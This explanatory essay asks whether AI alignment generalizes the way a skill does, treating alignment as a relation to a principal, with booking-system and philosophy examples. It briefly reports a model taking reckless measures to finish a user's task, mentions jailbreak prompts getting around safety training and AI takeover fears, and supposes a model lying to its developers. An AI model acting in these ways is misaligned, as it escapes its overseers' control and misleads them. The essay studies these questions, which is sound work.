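# Can an AI system's alignment generalize the way a skill does?

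## What does it mean to say that capability or alignment generalizes?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that aim at what someone wants them to aim at. Researchers usually study it separately from capability, because a system can be very capable and have the wrong aim, or have the right aim and fail to achieve it. Since 2022, much of the debate about how dangerous advanced AI will be has centered on the claim that a system's capabilities will "generalize further" than its alignment as it meets situations less and less like those it trained on. To judge that claim, we first need to know what it would mean for either one to generalize, which is much less obvious for alignment than it looks.

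A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried. A chess program that, when set to win, beats club players in nine games out of ten has the capability to beat club players, and it keeps that capability while nobody is playing. A skill is a capability the system acquired by learning or practice.

In law and economics, a principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, such as an accountant's client. An AI system can have several principals at once: the user, the operator (often a company building a product on the system) and the developer who trained it. Alignment is the fit between what a system aims at and what a named principal wants. An accountant who embezzles may be extremely capable, but her aims fit her client's wishes very badly.

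### New cases and a standard of success

The usual definition of generalization, which Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, take as their starting point, is the transfer of knowledge or skills from particular examples to new contexts. Machine learning has a more exact version. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), explain generalization as the relation between a model's performance on examples it has seen and its performance on examples it has not. They measure performance by expected loss:

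$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\mathrm{loss}(f, x)\,]$$

Here *f* is the system, *x* is a single case, and *D* is the distribution, meaning the cases the system meets and how often each occurs. The loss measures how badly the system did on a case, with zero for a perfect result. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over *D*, so common cases count for more than rare ones.

Nobody can compute this number exactly, because *D* includes cases that nobody has collected. A developer can compute the average loss over the training examples, and Hardt and Recht call the difference between the two figures the generalization gap. A system can have a small gap and still perform badly. A cow detector that flips a coin is wrong about half the time on both its training pictures and all others, so its gap is close to zero even though it has learned nothing. In the more demanding and useful sense of the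 word, a system generalizes when it continues to meet a stated standard, such as an expected loss below 0.05, on cases that were not in its training.

The cow detector example comes from *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). In the paper's version, developers train and test the detector on cows in grassy fields, so it may come to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow standing on sand. Some invented figures show how this affects the expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the detector gets 1 percent of field pictures and 60 percent of beach pictures wrong. If 95 percent of the pictures come from fields and the rest from beaches, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0395, which is within the 0.05 limit. If half the pictures come from beaches, it is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.305, about six times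 the limit. Whether the same detector generalizes therefore depends on the mix of pictures, and the question has no definite answer until that mix is specified.

Ilievski and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every statistical learner without prior knowledge generalizes equally well when performance is averaged over all distributions. So when people say that one system generalizes better than another, they must mean over a narrower range of cases, usually the kind that come up in the real world.

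The standard of success also comes from outside the system. If the loss counts only missed cows and ignores false alarms, a detector that answers "cow" to every picture gets a perfect score on every distribution. A farmer beside a motorway might tolerate this detector for a while, but an archivist sorting photographs would reject it. They agree about how the detector behaves but want different things from it. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put it, the loss and the distribution together specify the objective against which one evaluates learning.

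It also matters how the new cases relate to the training data. Established theories of generalization deal with new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They apply only in limited ways to cases from a different distribution ("out of distribution" cases), and Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantees exist for these in general. Nearly all the worries about advanced AI concern out-of-distribution cases, but it can be hard to tell whether a case is one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a task may be unfamiliar to the user but closely resemble material the model saw in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of general data. For example, solving an exam question written that morning is weak evidence of generalization if the training data contained a nearly identical question.

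Capability and alignment are also hard to compare because the same situation can be familiar for one and new for the other. For example, a model might have written payment software ten thousand times in exercises and now have access to a company's real accounts for the first time. The programming is routine, but the opportunity to move real money is new. A test in that setting would be an easy test of how far the model's capability generalizes and a hard test of how far its alignment does, and anyone comparing the two results would have to allow for that.

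### What an exact copy keeps

A thing's intrinsic properties depend only on the thing itself, while its extrinsic properties depend on its relations to the things around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with mass and weight as the examples. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for telling the two kinds apart: an exact copy of a thing has all the same intrinsic properties, whatever its surroundings, but may differ in its extrinsic ones. An atom-for-atom copy of a bag of flour, placed on the moon, would have the same mass as the original on Earth but about a sixth of the weight.

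Height is like mass in that an exact copy of Ben would be as tall as Ben. But whether Ben is taller than Ann also depends on Ann. If Ann is fifteen and still growing, Ben may stop being taller than her without changing at all. An old philosophical example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when her husband Socrates died, although his death was a change in him and not in her.

Being taller than Ann is what philosophers call a relational property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) distinguishes relations, such as marriage, which holds between two people, from relational properties, such as being married to Cleopatra, which is a property of one person, Antony. A relational property can also be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms involves a relation between parts of the body, but an exact copy of a person with that property would have it too. The properties that matter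 for alignment are relational in the narrower sense that a thing has them only because of how it is related to something else.

The word "tall" is easier to misunderstand than "180 centimetres" or "taller than Ann" because it depends on a comparison group that the sentence usually leaves out. Ben is tall among jockeys and short among professional basketball players, but "Ben is tall" has the grammar of a statement about Ben alone. Hearers usually fill in the group without noticing, so two people with different groups in mind can argue about whether Ben is tall while agreeing on every measurement.

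"Aligned" seems to be a word of this type. If alignment is the fit between a system's aims and a named principal's wishes, then a speaker who calls a system aligned without naming anyone leaves the hearer to work out whose wishes are meant. Capability seems, at least at first sight, to be more like height. People expect a copy of a system's software, on the same kind of computer, to be able to do whatever the original could do, and they do not first ask whom it belongs to. Both impressions can be disputed, but they explain why comparing the two is odd, since people usually credit capability to the system alone, while alignment involves a second party.

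### The claim, and whose wishes it concerns

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group in California, predicted a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected that AI systems would at some point begin to work really well in domains far beyond their training, but that the alignment they had shown until then would not carry over with their capabilities. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same claim earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky called it the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Other researchers dispute both men's reasons.

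Soares writes in one place that capabilities generalize "better" than alignment and elsewhere that they generalize "further". Yudkowsky says the two diverge once capabilities generalize "far" in item 21 of his list, and once they generalize "at all" in item 22. These are different claims. "Better" compares two scores on the same new cases, which is awkward because one score counts failed tasks, the other counts departures from somebody's wishes, and the two have no common scale. "Further" is easier to make sense of. It means that as cases become less like the training cases, alignment falls below its pass mark before capability falls below its own. This is probably the most sensible reading, though it still requires two pass marks and an agreed way of moving away from the training cases.

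Success is often easy to define for a capability, because a rocket either reaches the moon or it doesn't. Defining success for alignment requires saying whose wishes count, and Soares and Yudkowsky are both vague about this. Soares speaks of "your preferred objectives" and of directing a system towards "an objective of your choosing", and in his story about an imaginary AI company, the system is supposed to let its "operators" shut it down. "You" could be the reader, the developer, those operators or humanity at large. Yudkowsky mostly says "we". Both also use a comparison with human evolution, in which natural selection takes the place of the person whose wishes count, although it has no wishes. This vagueness is common. Ilievski and colleagues adopt a definition of alignment as making AI systems act according to "our preferences". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is more specific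 and defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants.

Soares could reasonably reply that the blank is deliberate, because the system will fail whichever principal fills it. He thinks that working out how to aim a powerful system at all is harder than working out where to aim it. This reply works for systems that fail all their principals together, which is the disaster that worries him. It works less well for milder cases, where principals want different things and the same act can be a success for one and a failure for another. Suppose a developer trains a system never to state medication doses, and a nurse asks for one in a hospital unlike anything in the training data. If the system refuses, its alignment with the developer has carried over to the new case and its alignment with the nurse has not. If it answers, the reverse is true.

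Readers have also disagreed about what is being compared. In one forum exchange, an alignment researcher had called the claim clearly true, and someone asked for an explanation. The questioner had at first taken the claim to be about traits a system already has, meaning that accurate beliefs and good rules of thumb keep working in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness do. The researcher gave a long answer, but the questioner replied that it did not establish this and seemed to be about what training produces. On that reading, if developers train a system with human feedback on many kinds of task, hoping for both general ability and robust alignment, by default they will get the ability without the alignment. The researcher accepted this as a fair summary.

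The claim that alignment can fail to generalize has two readings, and evidence for one need not support the other. As a claim about traits, it implies that a system can be honest in the cases it trained on and stop being honest elsewhere. As a claim about training, it allows that the system was never honest and only learned a habit that coincided with honesty on the training cases. That habit may carry over intact to new cases and produce results nobody wanted. A tester who catches a model lying in an unfamiliar setting cannot tell from the lie alone which of these has happened.

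To show that alignment can generalize the way a skill does, someone would have to specify a principal, a range of new cases and a standard for success. They would then have to identify something that the system acquired in training, that an exact copy would share, and that keeps its aims in line with the principal's wishes across those cases, much as an understanding of arithmetic lets a person correctly add numbers they never saw at school. They would also have to explain what happens when the principal changes her mind or hands the system to someone else, since people don't lose the ability to add when their teacher leaves. The opposing view is that what generalizes is always some goal or habit inside the system, and that whether it counts as alignment in each new case depends on what someone else wants. If so, Soares could still be right about the danger, but "its alignment failed to generalize"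 would poorly describe what went wrong inside the system. People who wanted to prevent it would do better to ask which goal or habit the training had produced.

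## Is alignment a property of a system or a relation to someone?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that its new model had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment", and added that in rare cases the model had taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task a user had set. The phrase does not specify whom the model was aligned with, and the reckless cases show why that could matter. The model was pursuing the user's task by means that worried Anthropic, but a user who cared only about getting the task done might have been quite happy with it.

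Yudkowsky had described the general form of this problem in 2008, fourteen years before *AGI Ruin*, in the essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. He imagines an artist, Fred, who paints pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Fred reasons that soft skin is more attractive than slimy scales and that the monster is smart enough to see this. He overlooks that attractiveness depends on the observer as well as the woman. Yudkowsky therefore writes attractiveness as a function with two inputs, or "places": an admirer and an entity. In the same way, whether a building is on the left or right side of a road depends on which way the traveler is going.

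"Aligned" can be treated the same way because one system can fit one person's wishes and clash with another's at the same time. A model that withholds medication doses may do what its developer wants but not what its user, a nurse, wants. If "aligned" described only the system, this would be a contradiction, just as nobody can be both 170 and 180 centimetres tall. Nobody finds it contradictory, so "aligned" must describe a relation between the system and at least one other thing, the principal.

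This doesn't make alignment a matter of opinion. Programmers can turn a two-place function into a one-place function by fixing one of its inputs, which they call "currying." Fixing one input of addition at 2, for example, gives a function that adds 2 to any number. Fixing the judge of attractiveness as Fred gives attractiveness-to-Fred, on which a given woman might score 5. On attractiveness-to-the-monster, she might score 0.01. Yudkowsky points out that everyone, including Fred and the monster, can agree on both scores. Similarly, "aligned with Ana" is a one-place description, and people who disagree about whether to please Ana can still agree on whether a system does. Her name can be left out as long as everyone has the same person in mind throughout.

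### What the word leaves blank

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the system fits. A system is directly aligned if it fits the goals of whoever operates it, regardless of the effect on others. It is socially aligned if it fits the goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds software to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants the results to be free of racial bias. The software picks up race indirectly from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't want biased results. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people engaged. He learns that it is making politics much more polarized, and carries on. The system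 does what he wants but is not socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit later retell the story with a Mark who is dismayed by the polarization. The software could be the same in both versions, and whether it is directly aligned would depend on how Mark feels about the result.

Alignment involves more than two parties for many real systems. The philosopher Travis LaCroix treats it as a relation between an AI system and many principals at once, including the companies that build it and the people it affects. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen from biased arrest records. The people it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough", with whom, and what has to be given up in exchange,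 since it makes little sense to ask simply whether it is aligned. The word "enough" is useful because alignment comes in degrees and different principals may set different thresholds.

Even when we know who the principal is, "what she wants" can mean several things. Korinek and Balwit mention instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose Ana asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The flight that fits her instruction leaves at 5 a.m. from an airport two hours away. She may have intended a cheap journey overall, including the taxi, which points to a different flight. Her past bookings show that she usually pays a little more to avoid early starts. If she knew airport staff were planning a strike on Friday, she would ask for Thursday. It is in her interest to sleep before the job interview she is flying to, and she believes that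 people should take the train when they can. A system could act on any one of these without satisfying the others.

Whether a system counts as aligned can also depend on which inputs are considered. Alignment researchers sometimes call a system "practically aligned" if its objectives never lead it to do unintended things on any input it will in fact receive, and "fully aligned" if they wouldn't do so on any physically possible input. Imagine software that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during a certain kind of storm. In a region without such storms, the software is practically aligned with its designers. If they install it on a coast that has them, it isn't. Practical alignment therefore holds only relative to the inputs a system will receive. Full alignment doesn't depend on where the system is used, but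 it is a far more demanding standard because it covers every physically possible input. Even so, it concerns only what the system does with the information it receives, so unintended behavior caused by tampering with its internals wouldn't count against it.

A statement that a system fits what Ana wants must also specify a time, because people change their minds.

Alignment therefore has at least five places, counting the system itself. A simple way to measure it is as the share of cases in which the system aims at what the principal wants:

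$$A(S, p, w, D, t) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,S(x) = W_{p,w,t}(x)\,]$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the outcome system *S* aims at in case *x*, and *W*(*x*) is the outcome principal *p* wants in that case at time *t*, on reading *w* of her wants. *D* is the distribution of cases. If a mismatch has a loss of 1 and a match has a loss of 0, the formula equals one minus the expected loss from the previous section. It is crude, since it treats every mismatch as equally bad and assumes the principal wants exactly one outcome in each case. But it is enough to show what happens when one of the places changes and the system doesn't.

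### A booking system that never changes

A booking system that always picks the cheapest trip is a fixed-goal system, meaning that it aims at the same outcomes whoever it works for. Suppose Ana wants the cheapest trip and Ben wants the fastest. They each send the system the same 100 requests, and in 30 of them the cheapest trip is also the fastest. The system gives Ana what she wants 100 times and Ben what he wants 30 times.

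Then Ana gets a better-paid job and starts to care about speed. The system keeps picking the cheapest trip, and her figure drops from 100 to 30, even though the software is the same as it was last month.

The table gives some other ways in which the two figures could move. Each row starts again from the original situation.

| What happens | Ana's figure | Ben's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Ana wants cheap trips, Ben wants fast ones | 100 | 30 |
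| Ana comes to want the fastest trip | 30 | 30 |
| Ben comes to want the cheapest trip | 100 | 100 |
| A cheap express line opens, so that the cheapest trip is the fastest in 60 requests | 100 | 60 |
| An update makes the system pick the fastest trip | 30 | 100 |

The software changes only in the last row. Ana's figure falls to 30 there, and it also falls to 30 when she changes her mind. Undoing the update would bring it back to 100 in the first case, but in the second there is no update to undo. If Ben starts wanting cheap trips, the system becomes perfectly aligned with him, and a company that tracked only customer satisfaction might wrongly credit its engineers. The new express line raises his figure even though neither he nor the software has changed, because which trip is cheapest or fastest also depends on the railways.

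The mix of requests matters too, as it did for the cow detector. Suppose 40 of the 100 requests are for short trips and 60 are for long ones, and the cheapest is also the fastest for 27 of the short trips but only 3 of the long ones. If Ben's work changes so that he makes 80 short trips and 20 long ones, and these proportions hold, the system will serve him in about 54 + 1 = 55 requests.

Now suppose the developers had trained the system on Ana's old bookings and then tested it on 100 new requests after she changed her mind. It would pick the cheapest trip every time, as it had learned to do, but this would give her what she wanted in only 30 cases. The developers might well write that its alignment had failed to generalize, even though the rule it had learned did generalize.

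### Changes that leave a thing as it was

When Ana changed her mind, the system underwent what philosophers call a "Cambridge change," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency* defines as a change in the descriptions that are true of a thing. The phrase seems to come from the British philosopher Peter Geach, who in 1969 named it after the Cambridge philosophers, Bertrand Russell among them, who had explained change in this way. Geach thought their account counted too many things as changes. By that measure, butter changes when its price goes up, and Socrates changes when a growing boy becomes taller than him. Every ordinary change is also a Cambridge change, because something that was true of the thing stops being true. But some Cambridge changes leave the thing's intrinsic properties the same, and philosophers usually call these "mere" Cambridge changes.

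The booking system stopped being aligned with Ana, though its intrinsic properties stayed the same. This was therefore a mere Cambridge change, like Xanthippe becoming a widow when Socrates died.

It is tempting to conclude that the system didn't really change at all, but philosophers have argued about this for a very long time. Duncombe, in *Relative Change*, a book on ancient Greek views of the subject, sets out three statements that all seem plausible but can't all be true:

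- No change in a thing's relations is an intrinsic change.
- Only intrinsic changes are proper changes.
- Some changes in a thing's relations are proper changes.

On Duncombe's reading, Plato held that when Socrates becomes the shorter of two people, something in Socrates changes. Aristotle thought changes in a thing's relations were incidental to it, while the Stoics accepted that a proper change need not be intrinsic.

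Philosophers still disagree about whether real change is simply the gain or loss of an intrinsic property. Pruss (2025), in *What is real change?*, doubts that it is. He takes seriously the possibility that every property of a created thing is relational because it involves a relation to God. In that case, things that plainly do change would be changing in their relations. Weberman, in *Cambridge changes revisited*, defends a narrower exception for things, such as social phenomena, that people identify by properties that aren't reducible to physical ones. A banknote is probably such a thing. When a government withdraws it from circulation, the paper stays the same, but it is natural to think something has happened to the banknote. If so, it matters whether we are talking about the booking software or about "Ana's travel assistant", which people identify by its job. The assistant may really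 have become a worse assistant, although the software is unchanged.

For practical purposes, it is enough that inspecting the software could never reveal the difference. A "mere" Cambridge change can still be harmful. A rise in the price of butter matters a lot to people who buy butter, and Ana now gets the wrong trip 70 times out of 100.

### Filling in the principal for good

Someone who calls a system "aligned" without saying with whom or what could reply that the word always refers to the same target. That target might be objective morality, the interests of humanity, or a published constitution, meaning a document of values and rules that a developer trains its models to follow. Once everyone knows the target, nobody has to mention it, and "aligned" can be used as if it described the system alone.

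It is logically valid to turn alignment into a property by fixing whom or what the system is aligned with. We can do the same with attractiveness, which depends on both the judge and the person judged. If we fix Fred as the judge, we get a one-place function, attractiveness to Fred. How much this achieves for alignment depends on whom or what we choose.

Objective morality would achieve the most. If some moral truths hold for everyone and never change, nobody's change of mind could make a system aligned or misaligned with them, so a case like Ana's couldn't arise. But *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has yet shown that objective morality is well defined, or that we could discover it and specify it to a machine. It also argues that if we asked an advanced AI to work it out, we would already have to know that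 the AI was aligned, because we couldn't check its answer. Separately, it is doubtful that people usually mean this by "alignment". Soares wrote of directing a system towards "an objective of your choosing", and a system that obeyed the true morality against its owner's wishes wouldn't fit that description.

The interests of humanity are a more popular choice, but they change as people are born, die and come to need different things. People's interests also conflict. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal form of social alignment in which a system serves a "social welfare function", a formula that combines everyone's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes. They regard this ideal as unattainable in practice. Societies can work out only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. Suppose a society consists of Ana, who still wants cheap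 trips, and Ben, who wants fast ones, and it ranks one trip above another only if both of them prefer it. In 30 requests, one trip is best for both. In the other 70, the cheapest trip and the fastest one are unranked, so whether the booking system is aligned with this society has no answer until somebody decides how to weigh Ana's money against Ben's time.

A constitution is a more stable target for alignment than a person's wishes, because a given version of the text doesn't change. "Aligned with the May version of the constitution" could be true of a model for as long as the model stays the same and meets the same kinds of cases. But the developer will have written the text and will probably amend it, and readers will disagree about how it applies to cases its drafters never imagined. Users who learn that a model follows the May version perfectly will still want to know whether that version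 suits them. Naming the constitution specifies what the model is aligned with, but we still have to ask whose wishes the constitution should reflect.

Two commenters on the essay's copy on LessWrong, a discussion site, made more specific proposals. One suggested that an AI should align with a worldview rather than a person's desires. In the commenter's example, a company's leaders want their AI to build a utopia, but some of its researchers persuade the AI to follow another policy. The commenter concluded that the AI would be misaligned from the company's point of view, but not from the point of view of people who don't want that utopia. This is a sensible description of the case, and it judges the AI's alignment relative to a different party each time.

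The other commenter thought most societies already answer "aligned to whom?" fairly consistently. Capable adults may decide matters affecting their own welfare, as long as they don't seriously harm others, and AI companies' rules of use are roughly the same. That is a good rule for deciding whose wishes count in a given request, but it doesn't remove the blank, and it makes the fixed-goal booking system look worse. Ben harms nobody by wanting a fast train, so by this rule he should get one, but in 70 requests out of 100 he doesn't.

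### The shape of the key

A developer may think none of this matters. The booking system suits Ana because of its rule, and the rule is the only part of the situation that the developer can build, inspect or repair. Whether a key fits also depends on the lock, but locksmiths can make a key fit by changing only its shape.

Much of this is right. If we hold the principal, her wishes and the requests fixed, any difference between two systems' scores must come from the systems. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would lie to its developers has good reason to start by looking inside the model rather than by asking the developers what they want.

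But a key's shape explains why it fits only together with the lock's shape. The same rule scores 100 with Ana and 30 with Ben at the same moment, so the rule alone can't explain why one score is higher. Nor can it explain why Ana's score dropped, because the rule didn't change. The system's inner make-up does determine which trip it will pick, and an exact copy would pick the same one. That could be called "alignment", but "picks the cheapest trip" is a better name because it stays true when Ana changes her mind.

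The developer could answer by building a different system, whose inner rule is to find out what Ana currently wants and book it. Her changing her mind would then not be a problem, and the ability to keep up with her would be a property of the system itself. This is a serious answer, and it depends on whether training can produce such a rule. But the rule still refers to Ana. A copy installed in Ben's office would keep booking what Ana wanted, unless the rule were to serve whoever was logged in.

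LaCroix adds that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still leave its principals with an alignment problem if they can't monitor or verify what it does. If Ana can't see the fares, she can't tell whether the system found the cheapest trip. That is a difficulty for her, and with a more powerful system it could be dangerous. But if the system finds the cheapest trip every time, it is serving her whether or not she can check, so it seems better to say that she doesn't know whether it fits her wishes than that it doesn't fit them.

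### Aligning which thing?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, start from the statement that "'Alignment' is a binary relation", which is the two-place analysis in different words. They then argue that researchers disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about what to align it to.

They describe three ideals. Task Reliability means that a system behaves on particular tasks as its developers intended. Social Judiciousness means that AI systems in realistic use, together with the people and institutions around them, don't create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover Avoidance means that the goals of future systems more intelligent than we are don't involve taking control from humans.

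Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. Reducing how often language models "hallucinate", or confidently state false things, makes them more reliable and may also reduce the spread of misinformation. But someone who fears an AI takeover may object to this unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

The booking system can be divided in a similar way. Suppose its owner shows it only the fares of partner airlines. The software picks the cheapest trip on its list, as Ana wants, but cheaper trips are on sale elsewhere. The selection rule fits her wishes, while the service as a whole doesn't. *The Problem With the Word Alignment* makes this point about products built on language models, whose effect on people comes from the model combined with its prompts, plug-ins, interface and users' habits. Some planning programs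 are an extreme case, because they are neither aligned nor misaligned with anyone until somebody gives them a goal. The same program can be part of a helpful assistant or a fraud.

Alignment can still be a relation, but the system's side of that relation needs to be specified as carefully as the principal's, because the choice affects the dispute about generalization. Under Task Reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so every failure of competence is also a failure of alignment. A system could then be aligned only on tasks it was able to do, and its capabilities would generalize at least as far as its alignment by definition. Soares and Yudkowsky clearly meant to make a claim that could have been false, so they can't have been using "alignment" in this sense. Christiano's definition, on which an aligned system is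 trying to do what its operator wants, separates alignment from competence. A system that is trying to make money for its owner can misjudge a share price and still have the right aim.

### Whether anyone could solve it

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* takes the relational view further than any of these authors do. A category mistake is treating something as a kind of thing that it isn't. According to the essay, people imagine that a clever team will one day publish the solution to alignment and everyone else will implement it. The essayist compares this to expecting a paper called "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". Spouses and children change, and countries make and break alliances, so people have to keep renegotiating these relationships. The essayist expects the same with AI, because humans, AI systems and the world around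 them will all change.

The booking example largely supports this. No amount of work today on a system with fixed goals can guarantee that it will suit Ana next year. But the comparison with marriage is a little misleading. A good marriage involves compromise because both spouses' wishes count, whereas the point of aligning a system with a principal is that its aims should fit hers. The system and the principal also change differently, since a developer can keep software the same for ten years but can't stop a customer from changing.

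One commenter on the essay asked why a system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating wouldn't count as the solution. This seems a fair reply to the charge of a category mistake. No single setting of the heating will keep a house comfortable, because the weather keeps changing, but a thermostat will, and inventing it solved a problem. Likewise, a method for building systems that reliably keep up with their principals could be a solution even if no single state of a system is.

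The reply leaves the principal unspecified. The commenter described a solved system as one that acts in somebody's general best interest, but wrote "insert X" instead of saying whose. The commenter thought that this question either fell outside alignment or presumably had objective morality as its answer, since any other choice would leave the world with many competing, mutually hostile agents. But a thermostat works because somebody has chosen a temperature. If Ana still wants cheap trips, Ben wants fast ones and they have to travel together, even a perfect negotiator will find 70 requests in which at least one of them has to give something up, and it will need some view about who that should be.

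## Is capability a property of the system alone?

Capability may not be a property of the system alone. It is defined as what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, and nobody can apply the words "reliably", "succeed" and "tried" by looking only at the system. The first impression that capability is like Ben's height, and that an exact copy of a system would share it, therefore needs testing.

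*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defends this definition and works out how it applies to large language models. Its running example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

### What a tester has to settle first

To test Kevin, a tester has to choose some vases and a way of marking his answers. Each vase is a "query", an occasion for him to show the ability, and the success condition is that his verdict matches what the tester already knows about the vase. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and the success condition is giving their sum.

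These choices can be good or bad. If the tester uses only Yuan dynasty vases, a perfect score is evidence of Kevin's eye for Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. The test should also resemble the conditions of use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies as favorable or unfavorable, its test should include many such reviews, so a test that suits one employer may not suit another.

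The tester also has to decide what counts as the system, which is easy with Kevin but harder with a language model. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of word fragments, called tokens, and scores every possible next token. To produce text, the function needs a program that cuts the input into tokens and a procedure for choosing among the scores. Companies then add hidden instructions, filters and links to other software. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the rest as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, and suggest that testers may count anything that stays the same in every test as part of the model. So what counts as "the system alone" depends partly on what the testers are doing.

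Kevin's background conditions include the light in the room, the time he gets with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze. For a language model, one important condition is the prompting strategy, which turns a query into the actual input. "What is 23 + 34?" and "Please add 23 and 34" express the same query, but a model may handle one better than the other.

A benchmark fixes many of these choices by combining a set of queries with a score. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but Harding and Sharadin don't define capability by them. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and those that do are rarely quite the ones people care about in use.

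### Three requirements

A tester who showed Kevin a single vase would learn little, because Kevin might have guessed. Capability therefore requires reliability, or success over a range of suitable queries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and chooses every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving the same answer as a good model to any question, yet it can do hardly anything. How much reliability is enough varies with the task. For example, a developer worried about hate speech may care whether a model produces it in even one situation.

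Kevin may also do badly when he is distracted or the room is dark, without losing his ability. Harding and Sharadin use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the ability itself) and performance (what somebody does on a given occasion). An account of capability should allow competence to stay the same while performance varies. This matters for language models, whose scores can rise sharply when the prompt includes a few worked examples. A "jailbreak" prompt can likewise get a model to answer requests it normally refuses.

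The remaining requirement is that the successes not be coincidental. Suppose Kevin correctly judges whether each of 200 vases is a forgery. He may remember the labels from having seen all the vases before. He may be picking out the worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries in this batch. Or he may have been very lucky. In each of these cases, his successes don't show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model instructed to answer "57" to everything will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

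Real models have passed tests in this way. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they wrote to make the shortcuts fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

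Requiring that success not be a coincidence ties capability to generalization, because a shortcut stops working when the cases change. But what counts as a coincidence depends on which cases are considered. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has already seen, Harding and Sharadin are willing to say that he can detect forgeries in that job, though he lacks the more general ability. And if wear distinguished forgeries from Ming vases everywhere, judging by wear would be his method of detecting them.

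### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use a simpler idea, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. On this view, failing in a dark room or on a bad prompt doesn't rule out a capability, but Kevin would count as able to detect forgeries when he is only remembering labels. In their own version, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, and don't claim that language models have a will.

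One proposed test of whether a model is performing a task is to vary the input. The output should change when the variation matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to say "57" fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

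Outputs that fail the test don't count for or against the capability. Suppose a tester finds that a model tried to add in 800 of 1,000 sums and refused or went off topic in the other 200. If it got 792 of the 800 right, it succeeded 99 percent of the time when it tried, although its raw score was 79 percent. If it had tried just 12 sums and got them all right, its success rate when trying would be 100 percent, but Harding and Sharadin would warn against relying on so few attempts.

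They use this to explain what some kinds of training do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers and developers use their choices to train it further. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, for example, but no less able to write it. The training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further training undoes it, and jailbreak prompts get around it.

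The test has several weak points. Taken literally, it gives the wrong result when a tester replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, because the numbers change but a model that adds properly still answers 57. So the tester has to choose changes with the right answers in mind, which is easy for sums and harder for essays. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. It can also be unclear how much rewording would rule out a memorized answer. Finally, two models could behave identically while working quite differently inside, and only examining their internals could show what each was doing.

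An older objection concerns systems that can't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies. If he chose to take one, he would take it, but he can't bring himself to choose it. The "would if he tried" definition therefore counts him as able to take one, though it seems that he isn't. Harding and Sharadin recognize that a model could be in the same position if its training ensured that no prompt could ever make it try to write hate speech.

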